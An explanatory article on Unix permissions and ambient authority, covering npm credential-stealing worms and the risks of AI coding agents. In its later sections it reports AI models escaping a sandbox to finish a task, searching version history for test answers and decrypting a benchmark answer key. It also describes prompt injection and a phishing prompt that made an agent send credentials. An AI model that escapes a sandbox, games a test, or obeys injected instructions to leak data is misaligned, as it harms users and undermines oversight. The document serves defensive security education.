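# Unix user-account security and software that acts on a user's behalf

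## How Unix decides what a program may do

On Unix and systems that follow its design, such as Linux and macOS, a program can normally read every private file owned by the person who started it. Suppose Alice starts a crossword game on a Linux machine. Her home directory holds her tax returns and the key file she uses to log in to her employer's servers. The game needs neither file, but it can open both because the system checks which user the game runs as, not which program it is.

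This matters for downloaded software because most people run programs written by strangers and never read the code, and each program starts with all of its user's rights. It matters at least as much for an AI agent, a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, such as running a command or editing a file. The user does not know those actions in advance, and text in a stranger's email or web page can steer them in an attack called prompt injection.

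### Processes, users and files

The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disks, the network hardware and the memory. A running program is called a process. A process can calculate with data it already holds, but to open a file, send something over the network or start another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel then carries out the request or returns an error such as "Permission denied".

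Hardware stops a process from bypassing the kernel. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a common arrangement. The processor has one bit that marks a privileged state, and the instructions that control which memory a program can reach work only while that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, passes control to the supervisor (the paper's term for the kernel) at a planned entry point, so the program's own code never runs with the privilege.

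The kernel identifies each account by a number called a user ID, or UID, and each process carries the UID of the account it runs as. According to O'Reilly's *Access Control*, a textbook chapter on Linux, many versions of Linux reserve UIDs 1 to 999 for background services and number human users from 1000 upward, but this is a convention for administrators and makes little technical difference. UID 0 belongs to the administrator's account, called root or the superuser. A group is a collection of accounts with its own number, and one account can be in several groups.

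Every file has a group and an owner, who by default is the user who created it. It also has nine permission bits: three for the owner, three for members of the group and three for everyone else. In each set, the first bit grants reading, the second writing and the third execution, which means running the file as a program. On a directory (a folder), the third bit instead grants search, the right to pass through the directory to reach what is inside. A file listing shows the bits as letters, with a dash where a bit is off. In the listing rw-r-----, the owner can read and write, the group can read, and others can do nothing. Administrators shorten each set of three to a single digit by adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, so rw-r----- becomes 640. Programmers often write 0640, where the leading zero marks a number in base eight.

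### The permission check

When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's UID and groups with the file's owner and group. The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* page and GNU's manual for the standard C library give the same rule:

1. If the process runs as root, the kernel allows the access whatever the bits are. There is one exception: even root can execute a file only if at least one of its three execute bits is on.
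2. If the process's UID equals the UID of the file's owner, the owner bits decide.
3. Otherwise, if any of the process's groups is the file's group, the group bits decide.
4. Otherwise the bits for others decide.

The kernel consults only the first class that matches. If that class doesn't allow the access, the kernel denies it, even if a later class would have allowed it. A course text from Oregon State University summarizes this rule as "Permissions do not stack". Chiark's guide *UNIX File Permissions* gives the odd but valid example of a file with the bits ---r-xr-x, which everyone except its owner can read and execute.

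Linux checks the permission bits first and applies root's exemption only if the ordinary check refuses access, as Viro's change to the kernel source code, *make exec_permission(dir) really equivalent to inode_permission(dir, MAY_EXEC)*, shows. This order doesn't change the result. Linux has also divided root's power into separate units called capabilities, two of which cover file access. One overrides the whole check, while the other grants only read access and the right to search directories.

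For example, a file named budget.txt has mode 0640. Its owner is Alice (UID 1000), and its group is the accounts department (GID 2000). Three people each open it in a text editor.

| Process | UID | In group 2000? | Bits that decide | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's editor | 1000 | no | owner: rw- | allowed | refused only if the owner bit were off; here allowed |
| Bob's editor | 1001 | yes | group: r-- | allowed | refused |
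| Carol's editor | 1002 | no | others: --- | refused | refused |

If Alice starts the crossword game, it also runs with UID 1000, and the kernel makes the access decisions shown in the first row, because the check has no input that identifies the program.

The table assumes that all three processes can reach the file. To reach /home/alice/budget.txt, a process needs search permission on every directory along the way, and the kernel checks each directory by the same rule. If Alice's home directory has mode 0700, which grants everything to her and nothing to anyone else, the kernel stops Bob's editor at that directory, even though his group has permission to read the file.

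Torvalds (2024), the creator of Linux, noticed while measuring the kernel's performance that permission checks took more time than they should, largely because of looking up a file's owner. He proposed a shortcut for checks that would succeed for any user. The kernel combines the three sets of bits with a logical AND, which leaves on only the rights that all three sets grant. If the requested right is among them, the kernel can allow the request without working out which class the process falls in. For a typical system directory of mode 0755, the three sets are 111, 101 and 101. Their AND is 101, so anybody may read and search the directory. For budget.txt, the sets are 110, 100 and 000. Their AND is 000, so the kernel has to do the full check. The shortcut applies only to files without an access control list, an optional longer list of users and their rights. Torvalds had not measured how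 much time this would save, but he guessed that a great many checks succeed for any user.

A file's owner sets its permission bits and can change them at any time. This is discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides which users may use it and the programs those users run inherit the permission. The alternative is mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that owners cannot relax. Under discretionary control, Alice can give every account on the machine access to her tax returns with one short command. The crossword game she runs can do the same, because the kernel treats a request from any process with her UID as a request from the owner.

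The same check is still standard. The 2024 edition of POSIX, the specification that Unix-like systems follow, applies it to all files (The Open Group, 2024). The specification lets a system add its own controls, but they may only restrict access further, not grant anything that the basic rules refuse. This allows for a sandbox, a restricted environment, enforced by something outside the program, that limits what the program and its child processes (the processes it starts) can reach.

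### How a process gets its user ID

Unix establishes a person's identity at login. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes the sequence, which has changed little in outline. A process waits at each terminal for someone to type a name and password. If the password is correct, the process sets its UID to that person's and then becomes the shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs.

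Each process then passes a copy of its UID to any process it creates. To run a command, the shell makes the system call fork, which creates a nearly identical child process. The child then calls exec, which replaces its program with the one the user asked for. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page, the child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs at the fork, and exec ordinarily leaves them unchanged. Suppose Alice types a command to install a software package. Her shell has UID 1000, so the installer does too. If the package contains a setup script, the installer runs it with UID 1000, and any program the script downloads and runs also has UID 1000. Alice may not know about the script or the programs it downloads.

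A child process also inherits its parent's open files. When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a small number called a file descriptor, which the process uses for later reads and writes. The child gets its parent's descriptors at the fork and can normally keep using them after the exec.

Unix has a deliberate exception to inheritance, which Ritchie and Thompson described in the same paper. Besides the ordinary permission bits, a program file has a set-user-ID bit, or setuid bit. When that bit is on, the program runs with the UID of the file's owner instead of the UID of the person who started it. Their example was creating a directory. On their system, only the superuser could make the system call that creates an empty directory, because a faulty one would damage the file system. Root therefore owned the command for making directories, and its setuid bit was on. Any user could run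 the command, which checked that the user was allowed to create a directory in that place and then created it with root's power. A modern example is passwd, the command for changing one's password, which has to alter a file that ordinary users cannot even read.

To make this work, the kernel keeps several UIDs for each process:

- The real UID records who started the process.
- The effective UID is the one that counts in permission checks. (Linux strictly uses a further copy for files, but the two are almost always equal.)
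- The saved UID holds a copy of the effective UID from the moment the program started, so that a setuid program can put its extra rights aside and take them up again later.

For most programs, all of these UIDs are the same number. But when Alice runs passwd, the real UID is 1000 and the effective UID is 0.

Ritchie patented the extra bit in the US (*Protection of data file contents*, 1979), treating the ordinary read, write and execute bits as already known. Any user can turn the bit on for their own programs without asking an administrator. Ubuntu's manual lists three cases in which Linux ignores the bit: when the process has given up the right to gain privileges, when the file is on a disk that the administrator has attached with setuid disabled, and when another process is tracing the program, as a debugger does.

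The sudo command uses the same mechanism to let a permitted user run a single command as root or another account. Root owns the sudo program and its setuid bit is on, so it starts with an effective UID of 0 no matter who runs it. Sudo therefore identifies the caller by the real UID, according to the Linux manual's *sudo(8)* page. It then checks a policy, by default the file /etc/sudoers, to determine what that person may run. The policy may also require a password, as DuckCorp's copy of the manual explains.

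If the policy allows the command, sudo changes identity. According to the Linux manual's *setuid(2)* page, when a privileged process makes the setuid system call, its real, effective and saved UIDs all change, so a process that moves from root to an ordinary account this way has no UID 0 left to switch back to. A command that sudo starts as root has all of root's rights, and its child processes inherit them. For a long time, running a program as root was the only way to give it a little extra power. O'Reilly describes this traditional Linux approach as an "all-or-nothing attitude", in which an administrator had to give a process root just to let it change the network settings.

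### The machine that many people shared

The rules make more sense in light of the computer Ritchie and Thompson wrote them for, a PDP-11/45 minicomputer with 144 kilobytes of memory. Its users worked at typewriter terminals, many of them connected over telephone lines. Ritchie and Thompson were proud that Unix could run on hardware costing as little as $40,000, which was cheap for an interactive system but far too expensive to give each person a machine. About 40 installations were in service, and people used them to prepare patent applications, process trouble reports from telephone exchanges and check telephone service orders.

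On a shared machine, the obvious danger to a person's files was another person with an account. Saltzer and Schroeder named "multiple use" as the key concern of their paper and saw the biggest complication as the possibility that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Unix addresses this concern directly by giving every process a UID and every file an owner. In 1974 the scheme was simpler than today's. Each file had three permission bits for its owner, three for all other users, and a setuid bit, but no group bits. The same bits also protected the hardware, because Unix represents each device as a special file.

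Programs gave less cause for worry. Ritchie and Thompson listed compilers, a text editor, formatting tools and many games, and noted that people at the installation had written all of them. Someone who distrusted a program could probably have asked its author about it in person. When Ritchie and Thompson wanted tighter limits, they placed them on people. The password file could name a program to run at login in place of the shell. Typists on a secretarial system went straight into the text editor this way, and visitors who logged in as chess players could not leave the chess program. The typists, however, soon needed and got a way to leave the editor so they could run the formatting program.

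### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also contains eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which people still use to judge operating systems. One of them is least privilege: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They proposed it mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs to examine after a privilege is misused. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that departs from one needs careful review but may still be sound.

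Economy of mechanism calls for a design small enough to inspect line by line. The user-account model does well here, because its permission check only compares a few numbers and reads three bits. Setuid programs owned by root make the system less simple, because each adds code that must be free of mistakes. The model also satisfies open design, the principle that protection should not depend on an attacker's ignorance of how it works. Ritchie and Thompson published their design in a journal.

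Unix only partly follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which access depends on an explicit grant. The permission bits work this way, since a bit that is off means a refusal. But according to O'Reilly's chapter, most Linux systems come with settings that let every user read almost every file. Unix also falls short of complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access to every object. It checks permission when a process opens a file but not at each read. If Alice withdraws Bob's permission while his editor has budget.txt open, the editor can continue to read it. Saltzer and Schroeder had asked designers to be sceptical of relying on the remembered result of an earlier check.

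The principle of psychological acceptability is that people should be able to apply protection routinely and correctly. Unix's categories of owner, group and others are easy to understand, but the permission bits give users no way to specify that a particular program, such as a game, should not read their tax returns.

The model falls further short on separation of privilege, which requires two independent keys, because whoever controls root needs no second key. A sudo password prompt adds a condition for a person at the keyboard, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in a root-owned setuid program bypasses it. The model also conflicts with least common mechanism, the principle of minimising what all users share and depend on, because all users share one kernel.

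The Unix model can keep each user close to least privilege, but it doesn't do the same for the programs a user runs. Bob cannot change Alice's budget, and Carol cannot see it. Alice's crossword game, however, needs only its word lists and somewhere to store a score, yet it receives every right that goes with UID 1000. Security researchers call this ambient authority.

The setuid bit lets a program run with its owner's rights instead of its user's, which can protect the owner's data from the user but does not protect the user from the program. Saltzer and Schroeder counted Unix among the few systems of the time that let users build protected subsystems, programs that alone have direct access to certain data. Suppose an administrator gives the crossword game to a special account with almost no rights and turns on the setuid bit. When Alice runs the game, it starts with that account's effective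 UID, but its real UID is still Alice's. The rules on the Linux manual's credentials page allow a setuid program to switch its effective UID back to the real one, so a hostile game could recover all of Alice's rights with a single system call. Part of what is missing is what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls confinement, which means letting a borrowed program use data while making sure that it cannot release them. The permission bits cannot express that, because the borrowed program and Alice's own editor run under the same UID.

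## Why a user's programs are not protected from one another

Ambient authority means the rights a program holds because of who started it, whether or not its task needs them. *Zero Ambient Authority*, an essay by grith, which sells security software for AI agents, traces the term to research on capability-based security and cites a 2003 report by Miller, Yee and Shapiro.

A laptop account holds nearly everything its owner cares about, whereas an account on a shared minicomputer was a small part of the machine. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, acknowledges that separate accounts act as a security boundary, but notes that in practice everyone works under a single one. Alpert sees no good way to withhold the password manager, the bank, one file of cloud credentials and the keys in the environment variables from a program that can access the rest of the computer.

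### What a program can reach without root

Suppose Alice writes software for a living. Any program she starts on her laptop can normally reach the things in this table without asking her for a password. The sign ~ stands for her home directory.

| What | Usual place | What a hostile program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | ~/.ssh | log in to the remote machines that accept Alice's key |
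| Cloud credentials | ~/.aws/credentials, ~/.kube/config | use, copy or delete her employer's rented servers and data |
| Publishing tokens | ~/.npmrc | release software under her name |
| Browser profile | ~/.mozilla, ~/.config/google-chrome | copy cookies and enter websites where she is already logged in |
| Shell startup files | ~/.bashrc, ~/.zshrc | run a command whenever she opens a terminal |
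| Environment variables | each process's own copy | read tokens that she set for some other program |
| Local sockets | for example, the SSH agent's | have a program that holds her keys use them |
| Other programs' memory | /proc/PID/mem | extract passwords and session keys, if the system's settings allow it |

The essay *Your coding agent has your keys* describes shell startup files as especially valuable to a thief because developers often keep cloud keys, access tokens and database addresses in them. Environment variables, named values that a process passes on to its children, spread such secrets further. If Alice sets a GitHub token in her terminal for one build and then starts the crossword game from the same terminal, the game and anything it starts get a copy of the token.

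Browsers often encrypt saved passwords, but the browser has to decrypt them while running under Alice's UID, so her other programs can often decrypt them too. SafeDep's *@fairwords npm Packages Hit by Credential Worm* documents an April 2026 case in which a script inside three software packages took passwords saved in Chrome, along with SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

A local socket is a connection point through which programs on one machine exchange messages. The SSH agent, for instance, keeps Alice's unlocked keys in memory and uses them to sign logins when another program sends a request through its socket. The socket's permissions keep Bob out but admit every program Alice runs. The crossword game can therefore log in with her keys while the agent is running, though it can't copy them this way.

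Memory is the one item in the table for which many Linux systems have an extra check. A debugger uses the system call ptrace to attach to a running process and then read or change its memory. By the traditional rule, a process can attach to almost any other process with the same UID. Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* calls this a particularly troubling weakness: an attacker who takes over a chat program can go on to extract credentials from Firefox or an SSH session. Yama is an optional part of the kernel that restricts ptrace, and an administrator can choose among four settings:

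- At 0, the traditional rule applies. A few processes are exempt, including those that have changed UID and those, such as the SSH agent, that have asked the kernel to refuse.
- At 1, a process can attach only to its own descendants, unless the target has named it as an allowed debugger. Browsers do this for their crash handlers.
- At 2, only a process with a special administrator's capability can attach.
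- At 3, no process can attach, and nobody can change the setting back.

Setting 1 stops the crossword game from attaching to a Firefox that is already running. It does not protect the files in Firefox's profile or stop the game from adding a line to ~/.bashrc that replaces the ssh command with a fake one the next time Alice opens a terminal.

Some desktop systems do check which program is making certain requests. For example, Alpert mentions that a program can't record the screen until the user explicitly agrees. These checks cover a few sensitive functions and leave most of what a program can do unchanged.

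### What the administrator's password protects

The root account protects the operating system's programs, settings and device drivers. *Authorization* (2013), an xkcd web comic by Randall Munroe, shows how little of a laptop's value that covers. Munroe drew the user account connected to bubbles for email, photos, PayPal and the bank, with the administrator account below it, covered in spikes. Someone who steals the laptop while Munroe is logged in can read his email, take his money and impersonate him, but can't install drivers without his permission.

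A hostile program running with Munroe's UID is in much the same position as the thief in the comic. It doesn't need root access because nothing it targets belongs to root.

explain xkcd's *1200*, a commentary written by readers of the comic, offers two objections. One is that the argument probably fails on a shared server, where someone who gains root can expose many users' data. That is right, and it is the situation Unix was built for. The other is that the password also hinders malware, such as a driver that records keystrokes. This is weaker, since a program with Alice's UID can often arrange to be there when she types the password. Malware in the Nx attack of 2025, described below, came close to doing so. According to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), a database entry that reproduces the Nx team's own advisory, it added the command "sudo shutdown -h 0" to the victim's shell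 startup files. The next terminal the victim opened asked for the system password and, on receiving it, shut the machine down. The attacker could as easily have put a fake prompt there that kept the password.

Malware without root still can't replace the kernel or read Bob's private files, and the administrator can examine the machine with tools the malware had no permission to change. These limits are useful, but they don't undo the theft of a key.

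### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its rights without being hostile. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the engineer Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The events had happened about eleven years earlier, on an operating system with protection much like that of Unix.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
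2. Hardy and his colleagues changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language people used. It wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory no matter who was running it.
4. SYSX also held BILL, the file of customers' billing information.
5. A user who had come to know that name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
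6. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the license and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license. Hardy's team meant it to use the license for the statistics and the user's rights for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority it was using. The system accepted the request because one of the two was enough.

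Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the directory didn't have a name yet when the programmers wrote the code for debugging output, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but somebody would have to change the compiler each time another sensitive file went into SYSX. The debugging code was correct when written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the license.

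Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before it opened a file. This would have protected the billing information, because the user had no right to write to BILL. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use.

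A Unix program with the setuid bit on can have the same flaw. If an account named sysx owned the compiler and the setuid bit were on, the compiler would run with sysx's effective UID, and a request to open BILL would succeed for any user. The compiler could avoid this by switching its effective UID to the real one before opening the debugging file, then switching back for the statistics. This is another form of Tymshare's hat-switching, and it works only if the programmer remembers to include the switch everywhere the program opens a file the user named.

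Hardy mentioned Trojan horses, programs that secretly harm the person who runs them, only in passing, as the "companion problem" in systems of this kind. They need a different defence from confused deputies such as Tymshare's compiler, which contained no malicious code for an inspection to find. A hostile crossword game needs only Alice's authority. If the kernel required the game to specify whose rights it was using to open her tax returns, it could correctly specify Alice's, and the file would open.

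### How the npm attacks used the victims' own rights

JavaScript programmers get much of their code from npm, a public registry of packages. The program that installs the packages is also called npm. A package usually depends on others, which npm installs as well. A package can also include a setup script, which runs with the UID of the user who installs the package. The attacks of 2025 relied on such scripts.

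Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of it, which stayed on npm for four hours. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account of the incident for the Nx team, explains how the attacker got the token needed to publish them. The project hosted its code on GitHub, where an automated job checked the titles of changes that outsiders proposed. The job could read and write the project's code, and it inserted each title into a shell command. The attacker proposed a change whose title contained commands. The job ran them with the project's rights, which the attacker used to start the publishing job and steal its token. As with Hardy's compiler, a legitimate program applied its own authority to text from a stranger, but here the text was run as a command.

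The second half of the attack was a Trojan horse. According to OSV's entry, the malicious packages contained a script that npm ran after installation. It searched the victim's files, collected credentials and posted them to a public repository (a project folder on GitHub) under the victim's account. Some victims didn't use Nx in their projects but had an Nx extension in the editor VS Code. The extension installed the newest version of Nx just to look up its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

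*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly, and investigators confirmed over 2,000 distinct secrets as genuine. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down. The attacker used leaked tokens to enter at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organizations, and made over 6,700 private repositories public. GitGuardian (2025), which scans code for leaked passwords and keys, counted 10,767 repositories in that second wave and found 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

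The script also looked for AI tools on the victim's machine and instructed them to search for more files. One version of the instructions was to search from the home directory for SSH keys, wallets and browser storage, and it included the words "do not use sudo". The attacker didn't need root access because the files on the list belonged to the user. This part of the attack mostly failed. Only about half the victims had such a tool, Claude refused almost a quarter of the time, and almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it restricted itself to its workspace folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files the AI search yielded. Ordinary code that read tokens and environment variables caused most of the damage.

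Shai-Hulud, a worm that the security company Socket disclosed on September 15, 2025, added the ability to copy itself from victim to victim. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how it spread. The malware searched the victim's environment for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent what it found to the attacker and also uploaded it to a public repository. Then it logged in to npm as the victim, inserted its code into other packages and published them, so that whoever installed those packages became the next victim.

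CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day, counted more than 180. Both figures count packages, not people or stolen secrets. The infected packages included some published by the security company CrowdStrike, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that a second version of the worm harvested a wider range of secrets, could take remote commands and had destructive functions. It also warns that an attacker can hoard some of the stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later.

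The largest well-documented case of 2026 is ChainDrop, a descendant of the same worm. It infected 444 packages in under four hours on August 4, according to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026). The attacker took over one maintainer's GitHub account and used it to release 11 infected packages, including keyv, a storage library with about 154 million downloads a week. The worm then used credentials from its victims to publish itself in 433 more packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) names the delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik among the firms with infected packages. The two billion in the title is the packages' normal number of monthly installs, not the number of machines infected.

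In keyv, the attacker did not change the library's own code. Likhith compared the infected release with the previous one and found two new files and a few changed lines in the package's description. One of those lines made npm run the first file before installation. That file downloaded an ordinary JavaScript runtime from its official site and used it to run the second file, which contained the worm. The worm checked more than 140 file paths for credentials, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a report on the Russian news site linux.org.ru. On GitHub's build machines, the worm also searched the memory of running processes.

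ChainDrop also planted settings files in the maintainer's repository. One made the AI coding program Claude Code run the malware at the start of a session, and another made VS Code run it when someone opened the folder, even if they installed nothing. As with a line in ~/.bashrc, the user starts a trusted program, which then starts the hostile one under the same UID. On victims' machines, the worm left a watcher that ran more of the attacker's code if the victim revoked the stolen GitHub token. Likhith therefore advises removing the watcher before replacing any credentials.

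Checks on where a package came from didn't stop ChainDrop. Npm can attach a signed record, called provenance, of the source code and build job that produced a release. The Nx team recognized the malicious versions of its packages partly because they lacked this record. ChainDrop's first releases had valid provenance because the attacker had used the maintainer's account to start the project's normal release process.

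By October 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described the pattern as ordinary. GitHub, which runs npm, has responded with npm 12, which blocks installation scripts unless the user approves them. This closes the fastest route, but it doesn't reduce what a package can reach once somebody runs the program that contains it, because the package's code then runs under the same UID as the script would have.

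### What the user account still does well

The rule that exposes Alice's files to her crossword game also lets her programs work on the same files. She can write a report in an editor, run a spelling checker on it, save a version with Git, compress it and attach it to an email. Five programs by different authors open the same file without anyone having to configure the kernel to allow it. If rights belonged to programs, somebody would have to decide which of the five may read the report, which may change it, and what access to give any program Alice installs later.

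Those decisions are hard to get right. At Tymshare, each time Hardy and his colleagues added a condition that let programs open more files, they made some secure program insecure, and each time they tightened one, they broke programs that had been working properly. The last version of the rule that Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s. The Unix rule is short enough for a user to predict what it will do, and that is most of what Alice needs to keep Bob out of her tax returns.

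The rule still protects accounts from one another. If Bob installs an infected package on a machine that he shares with Alice, the worm gets Bob's credentials, but it can't read Alice's home directory if that directory has mode 0700. Similarly, a web server normally runs under its own account, so an attacker who takes it over gets that account's files and not those of every person on the machine. Android uses the same mechanism to separate apps, giving each one its own UID. Ordinary desktop programs are harder to separate this way because they expect access to all of their user's files.

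## What changes when the program is an AI agent

A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI runs on Alice's laptop under the same rule as her crossword game, with UID 1000 and all the rights that go with it. But the agent has much more use for those rights. To repair software, it has to read and change source files, run tests and install packages, and nobody can list in advance which files and commands a given repair will need.

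### From the model's output to the kernel's check

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model usually runs on its maker's servers and produces only text. The harness is an ordinary program on Alice's machine. When Alice types a request such as "Find out why the tests fail and fix it," the harness sends the text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

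1. The harness sends the model one long text. It contains the maker's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and Alice's request.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its input. Here the tool is the shell and the input is "cat tests/settings.json", a command that prints a file.
3. The harness applies its own rules to the tool call. Depending on Alice's settings, it runs the command, refuses it or asks her first.
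4. If the command may run, the harness forks a child process, which becomes a shell, and the shell starts cat in the same way. Each new process gets a copy of UID 1000.
5. The cat program makes a system call to open the file. The kernel compares 1000 with the UID of the file's owner, finds that they match and that the owner's read bit is on, and returns a file descriptor.
6. The harness adds the printed contents to the text and sends it all back to the model, which chooses the next action.

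At step 5, the kernel has the file's path, the kind of access, and the process's UID and groups. It doesn't have Alice's request, her answer to any question in step 3, or the text that led the model to this command, because the system call has no field for them. If the model's command had opened the private key in ~/.ssh instead, the kernel would have made the same comparison and allowed it, just as it would if Alice had typed the command herself.

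Only step 3 and the model's own judgement can therefore separate a sensible action from a harmful one, and the harness carries out step 3 under the same UID as the commands it checks. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three coding agents could each rewrite their own settings files when running in the mode that skips approval. It did not test whether the harness would then follow the new settings.

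### Assumptions that fail

People have tolerated ambient authority partly because they could assume, among other things, that a program's behavior was fixed when they installed it. The crossword game's instructions are in its files, where an expert can read them and compare one release with the next, as Likhith did to find the worm in keyv. An agent's files give it a general ability to run commands, but which commands it runs depends on text it reads later.

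The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a model contacted a machine on the internal network in all five runs under Codex CLI, in one of five under Gemini CLI and in none under Claude Code. They suspect that each harness's standing instructions and tools explain the difference, but did not test those factors separately. Web browsers also run code that nobody has seen before, but their makers know this and confine each page's code inside the browser.

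A second assumption was that a program does what its user asked, apart from bugs. An agent, however, receives a goal and chooses how to reach it, sometimes in ways that surprise its makers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, reports that the company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognize a benchmark and decrypt its answer key, all without being asked. Anthropic expects better models to make fewer obvious mistakes but to find more ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

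The third assumption was that the data a program reads can't give it orders.

### Prompt injection

When Alice opens a stranger's document in a text editor, the editor only displays the words. Attackers sometimes take over an editor with a specially crafted file, but they do it by exploiting a bug, which developers can fix. A language model receives Alice's request, the files it reads and the web pages it fetches as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions that have her authority from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, a stranger might add a line to a project's README, the file that introduces the code, telling any AI agent to upload a certain file before it starts work. If the model follows that instruction, the harness uploads the file under UID 1000.

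Li and colleagues call this a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, because a process that holds the user's authority uses it on a stranger's behalf. It also resembles the first half of the Nx attack, in which an automated job pasted an outsider's title into a shell command. Programmers can prevent that mistake by passing the title separately, as data that the shell never interprets. Language models offer no equally firm separation. Developers train them to rank a user's instructions above text found in files, or put special marks around untrusted text. According to Li and colleagues, these methods are weak because the rule and the text it should govern reach the model through the same input, so the injected text can override the rule.

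Hardy's remedy, the capability, would only partly help. If the agent had to present a token for each file it wanted a tool to use, instructions in a README could not make it open Alice's tax returns during a software repair, because it would have no token for them. But it would have tokens for the project files it needed for the repair, so instructions to delete half the project could still work.

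Training makes successful attacks rarer. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt along the way. An attacker who plants text in many public projects gets many attempts. By contrast, the kernel will refuse Bob access to Alice's private directory no matter how many times he tries.

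Inspecting the software does not remove the risk either. An administrator can read the source code of a connector, a program that links an agent to a service such as GitHub, and correctly find it harmless. The connector can still deliver a README containing instructions to the agent. According to Anthropic, an investigator may find no trace of this afterwards, because the log records only a successful, authorized request.

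Injected text can also outlast the session, because coding agents keep notes in files that the harness loads the next time it starts. All three agents that Li and colleagues tested sent the text of such a note back to the model in the next session, and they sent a note in the user's settings folder in every project. Deleting the file did not fully remove the note, because the saved record of the earlier session held a copy. A hostile line in ~/.bashrc persists in much the same way, but that line is code, so a malware scanner has some chance of recognizing it.

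### Approval by a person

Claude Code at first relied on its users to catch bad actions. It could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved roughly 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic. An attentive user would also approve about that many if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Stronger evidence is that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

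A person's approval of each command, even if the person is attentive, is a poor substitute for an enforced boundary. A command as short as "npm test" can start dozens of programs whose actions the approval request does not list, whereas the kernel checks each of those programs whenever it opens a file. Some commands are hard to judge even when the request shows everything they do. Anthropic gives the example of a command that finds and deletes temporary files in a folder, which most programmers can read but most office workers can't. The company therefore chose a virtual machine over approval requests for Cowork, its agent for general office work.

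The request for permission can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the project's settings could name a command to run, and the harness read those settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the harness wait for the user's answer. ChainDrop later used the same kind of settings file.

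Sometimes the attacker deceives the person who approves the agent's actions. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee to ask for help running something and included a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one of its steps was to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

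Those 25 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked, and they are weak evidence of how often phishing succeeds in general. The attack matters because the instructions came from the user, so a defence that looks for text at odds with the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A request for approval would have gone to the person the email had just fooled. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same, and that the only defence would have been to keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach and block the outgoing message. The prompt then became a small hazard when staff posted it in the company's chat for discussion, because some internal agents read the chat. After someone pointed this out, staff added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

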